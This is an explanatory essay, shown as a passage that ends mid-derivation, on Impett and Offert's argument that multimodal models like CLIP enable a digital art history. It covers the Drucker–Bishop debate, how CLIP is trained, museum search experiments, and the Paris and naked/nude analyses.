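# "There Is a Digital Art History": Leonardo Impett and Fabian Offert's essay on art history and multimodal AI

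## Drucker's question and what computers could see before CLIP

*There Is a Digital Art History* is an essay by Leonardo Impett and Fabian Offert on what recent artificial intelligence means for the study of art. Impett teaches digital humanities (humanities research done with computers) at Cambridge and has a background in information engineering. Offert teaches the history and theory of digital humanities at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Their title answers the 2013 article "Is There a 'Digital' Art History?" by Johanna Drucker, an artist who teaches information studies at UCLA. Drucker's answer was, roughly, not yet. Impett and Offert reply that such an art history is now at least on the horizon, thanks to models that learn from pictures and text together, chiefly OpenAI's 2021 model CLIP. They add the condition that anyone who studies pictures through such a model must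 also study the model.

The preprint is dated August 16, 2023. The revised, peer-reviewed version came out in 2024 in *Visual Resources*, the journal that had printed Drucker's article (DOI 10.1080/01973762.2024.2362466). Citations often give 2022, but the essay must have been written later because it discusses a Stanford report from 2023. Most likely, 2022 is the nominal year of a journal volume that appeared late.

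### Digitized or digital

Drucker distinguishes digitized art history from digital art history. Digitized art history uses online images and databases. Scholars open files instead of ordering slides and find more pictures in less time, but they still write the same sort of article. Digital art history, in Drucker's strict sense, uses computational analysis, which must "change the way we understand the objects of our inquiry". By 2013 museums and libraries had put a great many works online. Drucker agreed that this was convenient but saw "no research breakthrough" in it.

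Drucker deliberately sets a high standard by measuring digital art history against the changes of the 1980s, when semiotics, psychoanalysis, Marxism, feminism and post-structuralism divided art historians and, in her words, "every aspect of art historical knowledge was shaken at its foundations". By comparison, a larger slide library is a modest change. Drucker asks for "dramatic proof-of-concept works", studies that show how digital methods give rise to new ways of thinking about art and change the idea of what a work of art is. She suggests a database tracing the sources of pigments in Western manuscripts and Renaissance painting, which could place a picture such as Van Eyck's Arnolfini portrait within global systems of trade and value.

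The article also claims that digitization "is not representation but interpretation". Someone chooses the lighting, the crop, the file format and the catalogue terms, and every later computation depends on those choices. Drucker returned to this point in *Digital art history*, a debate about the American scene (Drucker, Helmreich and colleagues, 2015), arguing that digitization reworks images so heavily that any analysis operates on surrogates and not on the objects. She expected the main gains to come from structured text and data, such as the Getty Provenance Index, where a query that would take years in the original archives takes seconds. Impett and Offert look for a digital art history in the analysis of image files, which on this view is an unpromising place to find one.

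Within months, Zorich (2013), in *The “Art” of Digital Art History*, used the distinction against art historians who believed that consulting databases already made their work digital. Others thought the distinction did harm. Zweig (2015), in *Forgotten Genealogies*, traced both categories back through earlier decades and argued that scholars had theorized and built digital methods more actively than is usually acknowledged. Schelbert (2017), in *Art History in the World of Digital Humanities*, argued that no one can draw the line, because sorting images in even the simplest database already applies a method, and the discipline has always worked by first making portable copies of its objects. This describes practice fairly, but Drucker's test still stands because it concerns what a study changes, not which tool the scholar used.

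The art historian Claire Bishop made a harsher criticism in *Against Digital Art History* (2018), written for a 2016 conference at Duke University. Drucker had complained that digital methods left the discipline unchanged, but Bishop argues that they make it worse. She writes that "theoretical problems are steamrollered flat by the weight of data." Much of her evidence comes from the first issue of the *International Journal for Digital Art History*. One article counted 1,840 works showing Aphrodite or Venus and found that artists turned to the theme 2.8 times on average. Another used facial-recognition software on 120,000 portraits and reported that "beauty" declined conspicuously in the twentieth century, which was already obvious from modernist portraits. The researchers had accepted a definition of beauty as averageness and symmetry without asking whose definition it was or who had chosen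 the portraits.

Besides weak articles, Bishop discusses a network map that the Museum of Modern Art in New York made for its exhibition on the invention of abstraction. She concedes that the map moved women such as Sonia Delaunay and Natalia Goncharova to the center of the story. But because it ranks artists by documented acquaintances, it leaves out the African artifacts on which abstraction drew and the empires that brought them to Europe. In her view, computation can indicate a pattern but struggles to explain its cause. She also makes the political charge that turning culture into metrics repeats neoliberalism's habit of measuring every sphere of life in economic terms, and that it suits universities that want the humanities to look useful. Still, Bishop uses quantity in her own lecture on contemporary artists who quote modernist architecture, scrolling through more than three hundred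 images to make her argument by repetition.

The two critics then argued by email in the summer of 2017 and published the exchange as *A Conversation on Digital Art History* (Drucker and Bishop, 2019). They agree on a good deal, including that some well-known projects are poor. Drucker calls the media theorist Lev Manovich's study of Rothko's paintings a disaster because it used files of unstated origin, perhaps scans of printed reproductions, rather than the paintings themselves. Her counterexample is Stephen Murray's work on Gothic cathedrals, where a wire-frame drawing preserves the proportion and scale that the study compares.

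Bishop and Drucker disagree sharply about politics. Bishop points to the low-paid online workers who label the data, and to the resemblance between cultural metrics and the scoring of university departments. Drucker replies that the history is longer, since William Petty was already writing about "political arithmetik" in the seventeenth century, and the universities that critics now defend have depended on money from the church, empire and the military. Bishop partly concedes, but suggests that even if digital humanities doesn't justify neoliberalism, it may be the form in which the humanities can be justified on neoliberal terms.

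Bishop and Drucker also disagree about what to expect of a new method. Bishop says that feminism and psychoanalysis were thrilling from the start, whereas digital projects accumulate resources for arguments that someone else may make later. Drucker repeats that digital methods have produced no breakthrough comparable to feminism or deconstruction, but says that they do not have to and that "the expectation ought to shift". She considers a well-built archive an intellectual contribution in itself. The digital edition of *Die Fackel*, Karl Kraus's Viennese magazine, lets a reader follow how Kraus changed his use of a single word over thirty-seven years. By 2017, then, Drucker had relaxed her 2013 standard, but Impett and Offert take up the older, stricter one. The discipline has not settled the disagreement either. Pugh, in *Digital Art History as Disciplinary Practice*, describes two parallel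 worlds, one that accepts digital work and a mainstream that ignores or rejects it.

### Why pictures resist counting

Literary scholars had an easier start. "Distant reading", the critic Franco Moretti's term, means studying thousands of books through counts and models instead of reading a few closely. It works because text is already made of separate units. Software can split a novel into tokens (words or parts of words) from a finite list, and these tokens form sentences, paragraphs and chapters whose boundaries nearly everyone agrees on. If the word "candle" occurs forty times in a book, the computer processes the same string of letters each time.

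A painting has no equivalent. Impett and Offert call this the Laocoön problem of computation, after the eighteenth-century treatise in which Gotthold Ephraim Lessing set out the different powers of poetry and visual art. It is unclear where a painted object ends, or whether the unit is a brushstroke, a hand, a figure or a group. Two painters who follow the same iconographic rule and give Saint Catherine her wheel may paint wheels that don't share a single pixel value. No finite vocabulary covers what pictures can contain. In the preprint, Impett and Offert call this the primary reason why digital art history diverged from the rest of the digital humanities. In the journal version, they qualify the claim with "maybe". The caution is sensible because words are less uniform than the contrast with pictures implies. In the conversation with Bishop, Drucker cites the literary scholar Laura Mandell's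 warning against imagining that a word is ever identical with itself.

Manovich got round the difficulty by giving up on units and measuring pixels. Zorich describes how Manovich and his students computed 60 visual features, such as color, texture and line, for each of 128 paintings that Mondrian made between 1905 and 1917. They then used a standard statistical technique to lay the paintings out so that similar ones sat close together. The geometric works gathered in one region and the representational ones in another. Plotted by hue and saturation alone, nearly all the paintings fell into a yellow-orange group and a blue-violet group. A person would need an extraordinary visual memory to see that unaided. But the method is limited to what pixel measurements can express, so it cannot tell that a picture contains a tree. The large-scale studies that Impett and Offert single out, by Diana Greenwald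 on the economics of nineteenth-century painting and by Matthew Lincoln on networks of Dutch and Flemish printmakers, mostly use records about art instead of the images themselves.

### Object recognition

In a 2012 interview, the art historian Horst Bredekamp was asked what machines that read images would do to art history. He said such machines were impossible. Specialists had told him that "even in a thousand years" no computer would recognize Van Gogh's painted chair as a chair, because a computer has no body. About a decade later, Impett and Offert replied with a picture of the chair from *The Bedroom*, which Google's commercial vision software had recognized and marked with a green box.

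The reply is a little too quick, as Impett (2024) later acknowledged in *Digital Art History as Critical AI*. Impett grants that Bredekamp was right to see a special difficulty in a painted chair. Computer scientists call this the cross-depiction problem, in which a system trained on photographs performs worse on other kinds of picture. ResNet, the network that won the main image-recognition contest of 2015, loses more than half its accuracy when finding objects in drawings.

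Impett and Offert use "object recognition" broadly, for any model that identifies unambiguous things in a picture, whether by labeling the whole image, drawing a box or tracing an outline. They include detectors of faces and body poses. Art historians have used these tools in their research. Impett and Moretti studied what Aby Warburg, the German historian of images, called *Pathosformeln*, the gestures of strong emotion that pass from ancient art into the Renaissance and beyond. Pose detection records the positions of a painted figure's joints and limbs, and scholars can use these measurements to compare gestures across many pictures. Other researchers have followed recurring characters through large collections by their faces.

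What the models can do depends on their training, which starts from a closed list of categories. The dataset MNIST has the ten handwritten numerals; CIFAR-10 has ten classes, including bird, cat, automobile and airplane; ImageNet has about 22,000 categories and some 14 million images. The software replaces each category name with an arbitrary index, and the network produces one score per index. Training adjusts the network until the correct index tends to score highest. Because the names play no part in this process, a network can sort numerals perfectly although nothing in its training places 2 between 1 and 3 or connects either of them with counting. People put the names back afterwards for their own convenience. Impett and Offert see the closed list as a holdover from the rule-based AI of earlier decades, which also began from categories that a programmer had fixed in advance.

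The training pictures are a second limit. Most training sets consist of amateur and stock photographs of everyday things, which researchers gathered from the web and paid online workers to label. Art seldom appears in them. In a passage missing from the preprint, the journal version calls the result an "implicit vernacular concreteness", meaning that the models suit ordinary objects in ordinary photographs and can detect nothing in an abstract painting. Some researchers tried to fix this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, on artworks or on new categories such as the attributes of saints. Few projects gained much from it, because retraining took a lot of data and computing power, the improvement was often slight, and by the time a team had adapted one model, someone else had usually published a better one.

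The networks do pick up some relations between categories, as their mistakes show. Qun Liu and Supratik Mukhopadhyay reported in 2018 that their algorithm, working on CIFAR-10, confused automobiles with trucks, dogs with cats, deer with horses, and birds with airplanes. The last pair shows that the algorithm was relying on how the images look, since birds and airplanes have little in common except that people photograph both against the sky. The other three pairs might suggest a grasp of what a vehicle or a pet is, but visual similarity can explain them too.

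Such errors also hint at something useful. If a network muddles things that look alike, then its internal numbers must record likeness, and a researcher can read those numbers out and ignore the final label. The list of numbers for one picture is its embedding. It is a vector, which one can imagine as an arrow from the origin of a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, often hundreds or thousands. To compare two pictures the researcher measures how closely their arrows point in the same direction. This is cosine similarity: multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths,

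cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The result is 1 for arrows with the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, three invented embeddings with only three entries each might be (3, 4, 0) for a bird in the sky, (4, 3, 0) for an airplane in the sky and (0, 3, 4) for a bird in undergrowth. Each arrow has length 5. The first bird and the airplane score (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96, while the two birds score (0 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.48. A search that starts from the first bird would return the airplane ahead of the second bird. A well-trained classifier would usually do better on birds, but the example shows how a shared background can count for more than a shared subject.

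Embeddings let a scholar search a collection by resemblance, without typing a category or relying on raw color or brightness. Impett and Offert regard this as the most promising result of object recognition. But the resemblance is still visual. Such a search can find everything horse-like in a museum, but it can't show what horses meant to the people who commissioned the pictures. So they place all these methods on the digitized side of Drucker's line, as "an automated extension of traditional, categorical metadata". The computer adds the same label to the catalogue that a cataloguer would, such as "chair", but does so faster and for a million pictures.

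Whether a neural network that analyzes paintings counts as digital art history depends on which half of Drucker's definition one applies. It plainly meets the half about technique, because it is computational analysis. The other half requires it to change how art historians understand their objects, and Impett and Offert find that it falls short. The study of Warburg's gestures is harder to classify, because measuring a *Pathosformel* forces a scholar to decide what one is, and that is already a question about the concept. Still, the scholars supplied the concept themselves, and the pose detector only located limbs.

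## The essay's argument: what CLIP knows about pictures

Object recognition remained part of what Drucker calls digitized art history because somebody had to write the list of categories first. CLIP has no such list; OpenAI trained it on pictures together with the text that people had already put beside them online, such as captions. Impett and Offert class it as a multimodal foundation model. A multimodal model learns from more than one medium, here images and text. Stanford researchers introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for very large models with many different uses.

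### Learning from captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes how OpenAI trained two neural networks together. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Pictures and phrases therefore become points in one shared space and can be compared by cosine similarity. At the start of training, the positions are arbitrary, so the comparison is meaningless.

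Each training step takes a batch of N pictures with their N texts. The software scores every picture against every text, filling an N-by-N grid. The diagonal holds the true pairs, and the other cells hold mismatches. OpenAI set N at 32,768, so one batch produces more than a billion scores. Training then adjusts both encoders slightly to raise the diagonal scores and lower the rest. Over many batches, this moves matching pictures and texts closer together and mismatched ones further apart.

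Write s_ij for the cosine similarity of picture i and text j, and τ (the "temperature") for a small positive number that training also adjusts. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( e^(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j e^(s_ij/τ) ) + log( e^(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j e^(s_ji/τ) ) ].

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right text for picture i, out of all N texts in the batch, as in a multiple-choice test. The second is the probability that it gives to the right picture for text i, out of the N pictures. Because of the logarithm, a low probability for the right answer adds a lot to the loss, which averages over both directions and all the pairs.

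Suppose a batch has only two pairs, and a picture scores 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with the other one. If τ is 0.1, the first fraction is e³/(e³ + e²), or about 0.73. If τ is 0.01, the fraction is above 0.9999. For a given τ, the fraction depends only on the gap between the scores, so a cosine of 0.3 has no fixed meaning by itself.

CLIP is trained to pick the right text for a picture out of 32,768. It isn't given definitions of objects such as chairs, but it learns to recognize what a picture contains, and often its medium, place or maker, because captions mention these things and recognizing them helps it choose. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, reports that the model did only slightly better than guessing when it had to count objects or estimate how far away the nearest car was, and that its answers could change with the wording of a prompt.

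Searching a museum's collection uses the same scores. The software runs every picture through the image encoder once and stores the vectors. When someone types a phrase, the text encoder turns it into a vector. The software then sorts the pictures by their cosine similarity to that vector, so some picture always comes first, even if none fits the phrase.

### From captions to entanglement

Impett and Offert's argument starts from captions because they free a scholar from the closed list. A scholar can use CLIP to search for anything that fits into a short text, including things that are not objects. Impett and Offert call such models "implicitly ekphrastic", after ekphrasis, the literary description of works of art, because the models learn about texts through images and about images through texts. They use the term para-visual concept for an idea such as "rhythm", which is not an object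 but which CLIP ties to visual features.

The pictures are different too. ImageNet's 14 million images are meant to be photographs, ideally with one clear object in the middle. Impett and Offert compare ImageNet with LAION-400M and LAION-5B, two open datasets of 400 million and 5 billion image–text pairs, which include drawings, paintings and pictures made on computers. CLIP itself was trained on a separate set of 400 million pairs, which OpenAI collected but did not release. The comparison also understates the increase in scale, because most classifiers learned from a reduced ImageNet of 1.28 million images, and CLIP had roughly 300 times as many.

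A model trained on so many of the internet's images also picks up the preferences they reflect. Impett and Offert write of an "exclusionary visual canon", which the models "continuously solidify and concretize" because people already use them everywhere. A search tool built on captions will plausibly favor the pictures that people have captioned most, making them even more visible. Impett and Offert assert that the models harden the canon, but they don't measure this effect.

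Critics of earlier models could examine the dataset. In 2019 Trevor Paglen and Kate Crawford found, for example, that ImageNet illustrated the category "terrorist" almost exclusively with people of Middle Eastern descent. Impett and Offert argue that such dataset critique becomes intractable for multimodal models, because the datasets contain billions of images and the makers often keep them secret. The essay's own examples suggest that secrecy is the bigger obstacle, since researchers have examined the LAION datasets but outsiders have no access to CLIP's. Abeba Birhane and colleagues found misogyny, pornography and malignant stereotypes in LAION-400M, and David Thiel found hundreds of images of suspected child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, which was then taken out of circulation.

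That leaves the trained model, which can be studied by running pictures through it and looking closely at the results. This is model critique, and Impett and Offert hold that anyone who uses CLIP on a corpus is already doing half of it. Their entanglement thesis is that "looking at data with multimodal models means looking at multimodal models with data." The search procedure supports this, since every score depends on the picture, the phrase and both encoders, so no ranking is a fact about the collection alone.

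The thesis is less helpful about how to distinguish the influence of the collection from that of the model. If a search for a painter's name brings up a piece of cloth, the reason may be the museum's holdings or what CLIP associates with the name. Running a second model on the same collection, or CLIP on a second collection, would help to separate these causes. Impett and Offert try a second collection once, with "Mondrian", but they don't use it as a control.

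Model critique also requires a model that outsiders can run. They can run CLIP because OpenAI published the trained network, though it withheld the data, but they cannot run many later systems. In *They are locking the black boxes*, Impett (2025) again uses CLIP as his example and argues that scholars need new methods as AI systems become more closed.

### Searching the museums

The essay's evidence for para-visual concepts comes from imgs.ai, a search engine that Offert built with the art historian Peter Bell. Offert and Bell describe it in *imgs.ai. A Multimodal Search Engine for Digital Art History* (2023). The engine computes the vectors for a museum's pictures in advance and usually returns results in under a second. A user can mark a result as a good or bad example to shift the next search toward or away from it. When Offert and Bell searched pictures from the Museum of Modern Art in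 New York (MoMA) for "a photograph by August Sander" and then selected a portrait of two people, the second round showed only Sander's group portraits, even though the engine had used no catalogue data.

A search for "rhythm" at MoMA returned sheet music, album covers, loudspeakers, pictures that resemble sound waves and abstract works with regular patterns. No list of object categories would bring these together, so the example shows something new. But some results were just pictures containing letters from the word "rhythm". OpenAI reports that CLIP learned to read text in images, so this para-visual concept is partly based on spelling.

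Impett and Offert spend longest on *Las Meninas*, Velázquez's 1656 painting of the Spanish court. It shows a painter, possibly Velázquez himself, at a canvas we see only from behind, while a mirror on the far wall reflects the king and queen. Its subject is making and looking at pictures. Google's object recognition software found people and a dog in it and labeled the easel "furniture".

Impett and Offert then typed "Las Meninas" into imgs.ai and searched MoMA, which doesn't own the painting. The results included Richard Hamilton's print *Picasso's Meninas* (1973), which keeps Velázquez's arrangement but fills it with figures from Picasso. The search also returned photographs by Robert Doisneau and Joel Meyerowitz that play on who is looking at whom. They conclude that CLIP connected the Hamilton print to Velázquez through "compositional similarity".

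CLIP may have found Hamilton's print through a learned caption rather than its composition. This is an inference. The search started from two typed words, without an image of Velázquez's painting, and the print has "Meninas" in its title. If OpenAI's training data included a web image of the print next to that title, training would have associated the picture with the word regardless of composition. Radford and colleagues gathered their image-text pairs by looking for texts that contained any of 500,000 search terms, including the titles of much-searched Wikipedia articles. "Las Meninas" could easily be one of those terms. Composition also depends on spatial relations, which the journal version of the essay lists among the things CLIP handles badly.

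The photographs need a different explanation, because their titles do not mention Velázquez. Offert and Bell say Meyerowitz's was taken at the Jeu de Paume, a Paris museum. Perhaps many web images captioned "Las Meninas" show visitors in front of the canvas, so the phrase retrieves images of people near framed pictures. That association would still be interesting, but it would be much less than understanding representation.

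Testing whether CLIP responds to composition or to a learned caption would require pictures that cannot have been in CLIP's training data. An artist could make pairs of new drawings, with unfamiliar figures in Velázquez's arrangement in one and the same figures scattered at random in the other, and add them to the MoMA images without titles before the search is repeated. If the drawings with Velázquez's arrangement regularly ranked higher, composition would have some effect on the ranking. If they did not, while Hamilton's print stayed near the top, the learned caption would be the better explanation. The heatmaps that imgs.ai offers would not settle the question, because they show which part of an image a score comes from but not whether CLIP has learned a pattern or a title. For "man with turban" at the Rijksmuseum, for example, the heatmap picked out the headgear in a Rembrandt of 1635.

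The journal version adds three searches to show that CLIP can also handle abstraction. A search for "Mondrian" in the Rijksmuseum's collection returned work by Theo van Doesburg, who painted in a similar way. In the collection of the Metropolitan Museum in New York, the same search returned unrelated objects photographed next to a color calibration card. A search there for "Malevich" returned nearly empty black or white book pages, and one for "Rothko" returned velvety Renaissance silk, in which color and texture depend on each other.

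The silk is the best of these examples because a historian might not have thought of the comparison and can learn from it. The calibration card is more awkward because it belongs to the museum's photograph and not to the object, so CLIP was matching a trace of digitization. The match illustrates Drucker's warning that a digital file already contains someone's choices, though Impett and Offert present it as evidence that CLIP can read abstraction.

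These examples show that CLIP can return suggestive results, but not how often it does, because Impett and Offert don't give the rank of any result, the number of results they looked at or the searches that failed. A large museum will usually contain a few pictures that an imaginative viewer can connect with almost any phrase. Offert and Bell acknowledge that imgs.ai also produces disappointments and misunderstandings, and the journal version warns that CLIP may ignore a word that was rare in its training data without giving any sign of it.

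### What the tests measure

Test results support the claim that CLIP copes better with pictures other than photographs. Impett reports in *The Art Bulletin* that CLIP's accuracy drops by just 16 percent from photographs to drawings, while ResNet loses more than half. He attributes this partly to training data that are larger and less exclusively photographic. The figures match a comparison by Radford and colleagues. Their best CLIP model and a ResNet both identified 76.2 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, but on sketches of the same categories CLIP scored 60.2 percent and the ResNet 25.2 percent. The 16 percent is therefore a drop in percentage points, and CLIP lost about a fifth of its accuracy. The improvement is large, but the test only measures whether a model can name ordinary things.

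CLIP did much worse on art-historical categories. In *Have Large Vision-Language Models Mastered Art History?*, Strafforello, Soydaner and colleagues (2024) gave CLIP a list of styles and took as its answer the one whose text vector was closest to the painting's image vector. CLIP was right for about 25 percent of the paintings in WikiArt, a large online collection, compared with 71 percent for a network trained specifically for the task. On 147 canonical works that art historians chose, CLIP scored 37 percent. Many of its errors were between neighboring styles such as Baroque and Rococo, but it also classed the *Mona Lisa* as Minimalism. GPT-4o, a general chat model that newer systems have overtaken, identified the style of 65 percent of the canonical works.

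CLIP named the right artist for 63 percent of those 147 works, far more often than it named the right style. Strafforello and colleagues suggest that this is because famous artists are common on the internet. This fits the explanation of the Hamilton print through captions, because it suggests that CLIP is better at attaching names to well-known pictures than at recognizing what their styles have in common. On WikiArt, its score for artists fell to 26 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since WikiArt includes more than a thousand artists, while the canonical set has far fewer and many of its works are by Picasso.

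The results for dating are more favorable. In *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision–Language Models*, Schneider and Bell (2026) used 6,000 paintings, prints, drawings and sculptures from Wikidata, spread evenly over the years 1401 to 2000. They left the image models unchanged and trained a separate program to estimate a date from each embedding. The estimates were off by about 66 years on average with CLIP's embeddings, and by 68 and 71 years with those of two other models trained on images and text. The error was 87 and 102 years for two models trained on images alone, and about 144 years for guessing without looking at the picture. Training on text probably helps, as Impett and Offert's argument would predict, but this comparison isn't proof because the models also differ in other ways.

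An average error of 66 years is too large for most attributions, and the program had to give a range of about 235 years to be right about 80 percent of the time. Schneider and Bell also doubt that the models have learned historical time as such. They use the term "temporal entanglement" because what looks like knowledge of dates is mixed up with the history of what museums collected, catalogued and photographed. In the examples they inspected, non-Western objects often seemed to receive dates that fitted a European chronology. This gives some support to the claim of an exclusionary canon, although they picked the examples by hand and cannot say how common the problem is.

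One of Schneider and Bell's examples shows how hard such errors are to interpret. The record for a pulpit design by an artist named de Coxie gives the date 1961, but the model dated the design much earlier. They infer that the model dated the old-fashioned religious ornament instead of the drawing. But the Coxies were a family of Flemish painters active from the sixteenth century to the early eighteenth, so the record may be wrong and the model's date may be closer to the truth.

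### From preprint to journal version

In the August 2023 preprint, Impett and Offert write that CLIP has a "mental image" of Paris. The journal version uses more cautious wording. In all but a few places, it replaces "mental image" with "vector imaginary", the culturally shaped picture of a word that CLIP's embedding space contains. The new term covers both the pictures that go with a word and the words that go with a picture, without implying that CLIP has a mind.

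The preprint discusses bias mostly in a footnote near the end, whereas the journal version gives it several paragraphs in the main text, including the findings about LAION. The journal version's abstract also puts more emphasis on bias. The preprint's abstract says that the models have seen large parts of "the Western visual canon", while the later one uses the word "exclusionary", which draws attention to what is missing from the data.

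Impett and Offert put "understand" in quotation marks in the preprint, and in the journal version they also insist that readers take those marks seriously. They write that they are "not suggesting that CLIP has an 'idea' of representation, or abstraction", and that it cannot explain any concept it has learned. They are interested in the fact that a system that cannot abstract produces results that look like abstraction. But they keep the sentence about Hamilton's composition, which is a stronger claim than this position allows.

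They also deny having produced one of the "dramatic proof-of-concept works" that Drucker asked for. The preprint does not include this denial. It ends by saying that the new tasks fit what art history already does best, which is to place complex visual objects in their historical setting. The journal version ends by proposing that art historians study the biases and glitches of machine vision in their own right. Its two experiments, on street views of Paris and on the words "naked" and "nude", are first attempts at this.

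## The two experiments: Paris street views and the naked/nude plot

Both experiments use pictures to find out what CLIP associates with a word. CLIP-MAP scores street views of Paris against the city's name, and 2D CLIP scores works from a museum against the words "naked" and "nude". Impett and Offert put both tools online for free so that others can reproduce the results.

### CLIP-MAP

The question behind CLIP-MAP, "What makes Paris look like Paris?", comes from an earlier computer-science project to identify the windows, balconies and street signs typical of the city. Impett and Offert collected 10,000 images from Google Street View at regular intervals of latitude and longitude, so the sample includes parking lots as well as monuments. They scored each image against the phrase "A photo of Paris" and plotted the scores as a heat map, with red for strong associations and blue for weak ones.

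The design is neat because the phrase is equally true of all 10,000 images. Any differences in their scores must therefore come from what CLIP has learned to associate with the phrase.

Scores are highest in the center, roughly within four kilometers of the Île de la Cité, and at landmarks such as the Arc de Triomphe. They drop sharply toward the edge of the city. One of the least "Parisian" images shows the parking lot of a modern nine-story housing development. Impett and Offert conclude that CLIP's Paris consists of landmarks and the boulevards from Baron Haussmann's nineteenth-century rebuilding of the city.

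Impett and Offert then tried other words on the same images. "A photo of Los Angeles" gives a fairly even map with a few hotspots, mostly near the edge, and one high-scoring image shows an empty road between low industrial buildings. The most "New York" image shows a bus in front of a large brutalist office block, and it is also among the most "dystopian". The most "dystopian" image shows the inside of a laser tag hall on the outskirts. These top-scoring images tell us less than the maps do, because Impett and Offert don't report how high they scored.

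They infer that CLIP's picture of Paris owes much to tourism, and also to national identity and state power. The tourism explanation fits CLIP's training on images paired with captions. People who post a photograph of the Arc de Triomphe are likely to write "Paris" under it, while someone who photographs a suburban parking lot has little reason to. The influence of state power is harder to establish from the scores, since the same monuments draw tourists and represent the nation.

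The Los Angeles map is a partial control. If the center had scored highest for every city's name, the Paris map might only have shown that CLIP gives busy old streets high scores. But the Los Angeles map doesn't show whether the red area is specific to Paris. Scoring street views of Lyon or Brussels against the Paris phrase would help. If boulevards there scored higher than the Parisian suburbs, CLIP's "Paris" would be a kind of street found in several cities, which would strengthen the argument about a vector imaginary.

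Text in the images is a more troublesome influence. The search for "rhythm" returned pictures that merely contained letters from the word, and street views are full of text on shop signs, posters and buses. The word "Paris" probably appears more often near the monuments than in a housing estate. Blurring the text before scoring the images would show how much of the pattern depends on it. The Arc de Triomphe would probably still rank near the top, but a street of souvenir shops might rank lower.

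Impett and Offert can imagine similar maps of gardens, graffiti or gentrification. In the journal version they add that they are not proposing a new tool for architects or urban planners, because the training data carry the internet's biases of race, gender, class and Eurocentrism. This restriction is sensible, since a CLIP map of "gentrification" would show which streets resemble pictures that people online have described with that word, and these may not be the streets where rents have risen. Impett and Offert want to reverse the procedure and have people use their knowledge of cities and images to study the model.

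### Naked and nude

English has two words for an unclothed body, "naked" and "nude", where most European languages have one, and critics have argued over the difference. Kenneth Clark's book *The Nude* (1956) associates nakedness with embarrassment and the nude with a "balanced, prosperous and confident body", though Clark admitted that eighteenth-century critics had forced the noun "nude" into the language. John Berger answered in *Ways of Seeing* (1972) that a body can be naked on its own but "has to be seen as an object in order to become a nude". Berger thought the confidence Clark saw in the nude was closer to being on sale. (The journal version credits Berger with coining "male gaze", but the term is usually traced to the film theorist Laura Mulvey's 1975 work.) Lynda Nead rejects the division in *The Female Nude*, arguing that there "can be no naked 'other' to the nude" because we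 never meet a body outside representation.

Impett and Offert chose "naked" and "nude" because the two ideas are so hard to separate. They took 1,000 images from the collection of the Art Institute of Chicago and plotted each by its similarity to "naked" on the horizontal axis and to "nude" on the vertical axis. The points form a thick diagonal line, so images that score higher on one word also score higher on the other. They expected this, and they interpret the small departures from the line. Images above it are more "nude" and images below it more "naked".

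Jules Joseph Lefebvre's *Odalisque* (1874), a woman lying on red cushions with her back to the viewer, is the most "nude" in this sense. Many other reclining and seated women fall above the line, as does Tintoretto's violent *Tarquin and Lucretia*. Ferdinand Hodler's *Day (Truth)*, from the late 1890s, is the most "naked". The woman in it stands upright, faces the viewer and stretches out her arms, so by Clark's definition she should be a nude. The classical male sculptures also come out as naked, among them a Hercules after Lysippos, whom Clark credited with "some of the finest nudes in art".

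In the preprint, Impett and Offert state that CLIP's nude is gendered and depends on medium. In the journal version, they write that it "seems strongly gendered" and only ask whether medium matters too. If anything, their examples suggest that medium matters more than gender. The unclothed men in this collection appear either beside women or in sculpture, so comparing male sculptures with paintings of women changes gender and medium at once. The one example that separates the two is the museum's copy of the Knidos Aphrodite, a sculpture of a female figure, which falls on the naked side with the men. But the statue has lost its head and limbs, and a single work can't settle the question.

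Alfred Stieglitz's photograph of Georgia O'Keeffe's bare torso has the highest score on both words, placing it at the far top right of the plot. Impett and Offert connect this with the dominance of photographs in computer vision, and with Nead's view that the naked and the nude cannot be separated. The first connection is plausible, but the photograph is also a close view of a torso with almost nothing else in it, and a painting cropped to the same area might score as high.

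### The arithmetic of the diagonal

Some of the diagonal would appear whatever the pictures showed. Let v be the vector of an image and t_naked and t_nude the vectors of the two words, all scaled to length 1. The gap between the image's two scores is

v·t_nude − v·t_naked = v·(t_nude − t_naked).

Because v has length 1, the gap cannot be larger than the length of t_nude − t_naked. If the two words have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared length of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, so the gap cannot exceed √0.2, or about 0.45. The 0.9 is illustrative but realistic for near-synonyms. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) gives a CLIP similarity of 0.94 for "a person" and "a human", and 0.84 for "people" and "a pedestrian".

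A limit of 0.45 is loose, since a picture and a text that fit each other well often score only about 0.3 in CLIP. The similarity of the two words affects the shape of the cloud more. If the image vectors were spread evenly in all directions, the correlation between the two scores would also be 0.9, and the cloud would be √(1.9/0.1), or about 4.4, times as long as it is wide. A thousand random vectors that represent no pictures would produce the same diagonal. The real image vectors are not spread evenly, so the plot could be narrower or wider. Impett and Offert report no correlation to compare with 0.9.

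The departures from the diagonal are more informative, but whether an image falls "above" the line depends on where the line is drawn. Suppose the 1,000 images average 0.20 for "naked" and 0.22 for "nude", and one picture scores 0.24 and 0.25. Its raw score is 0.01 higher for "nude". Relative to the averages, however, the picture is more naked, because it is 0.04 above the mean for "naked" and only 0.03 above the mean for "nude". Impett and Offert mention an "imaginary diagonal line" but don't specify whether it marks equal raw scores or equal distances from the averages.

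The choice can matter because CLIP's image vectors are not centered on the origin, as Levi and Gilboa (2024) found in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*. If they were, the two averages would both be close to zero. Levi and Gilboa used a standard set of captioned photographs and examined the vectors before CLIP scales them to length 1. Images and texts lie in two separate shells, each shaped like a stretched and tilted sphere. The center of the image shell is nearly as far from the origin as it is from the shell's edge. Two of a vector's 512 numbers are enough to tell every time whether it represents an image or a text.

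Write m for the average image vector of the collection. Each gap then splits into two parts,

v·(t_nude − t_naked) = m·(t_nude − t_naked) + (v − m)·(t_nude − t_naked).

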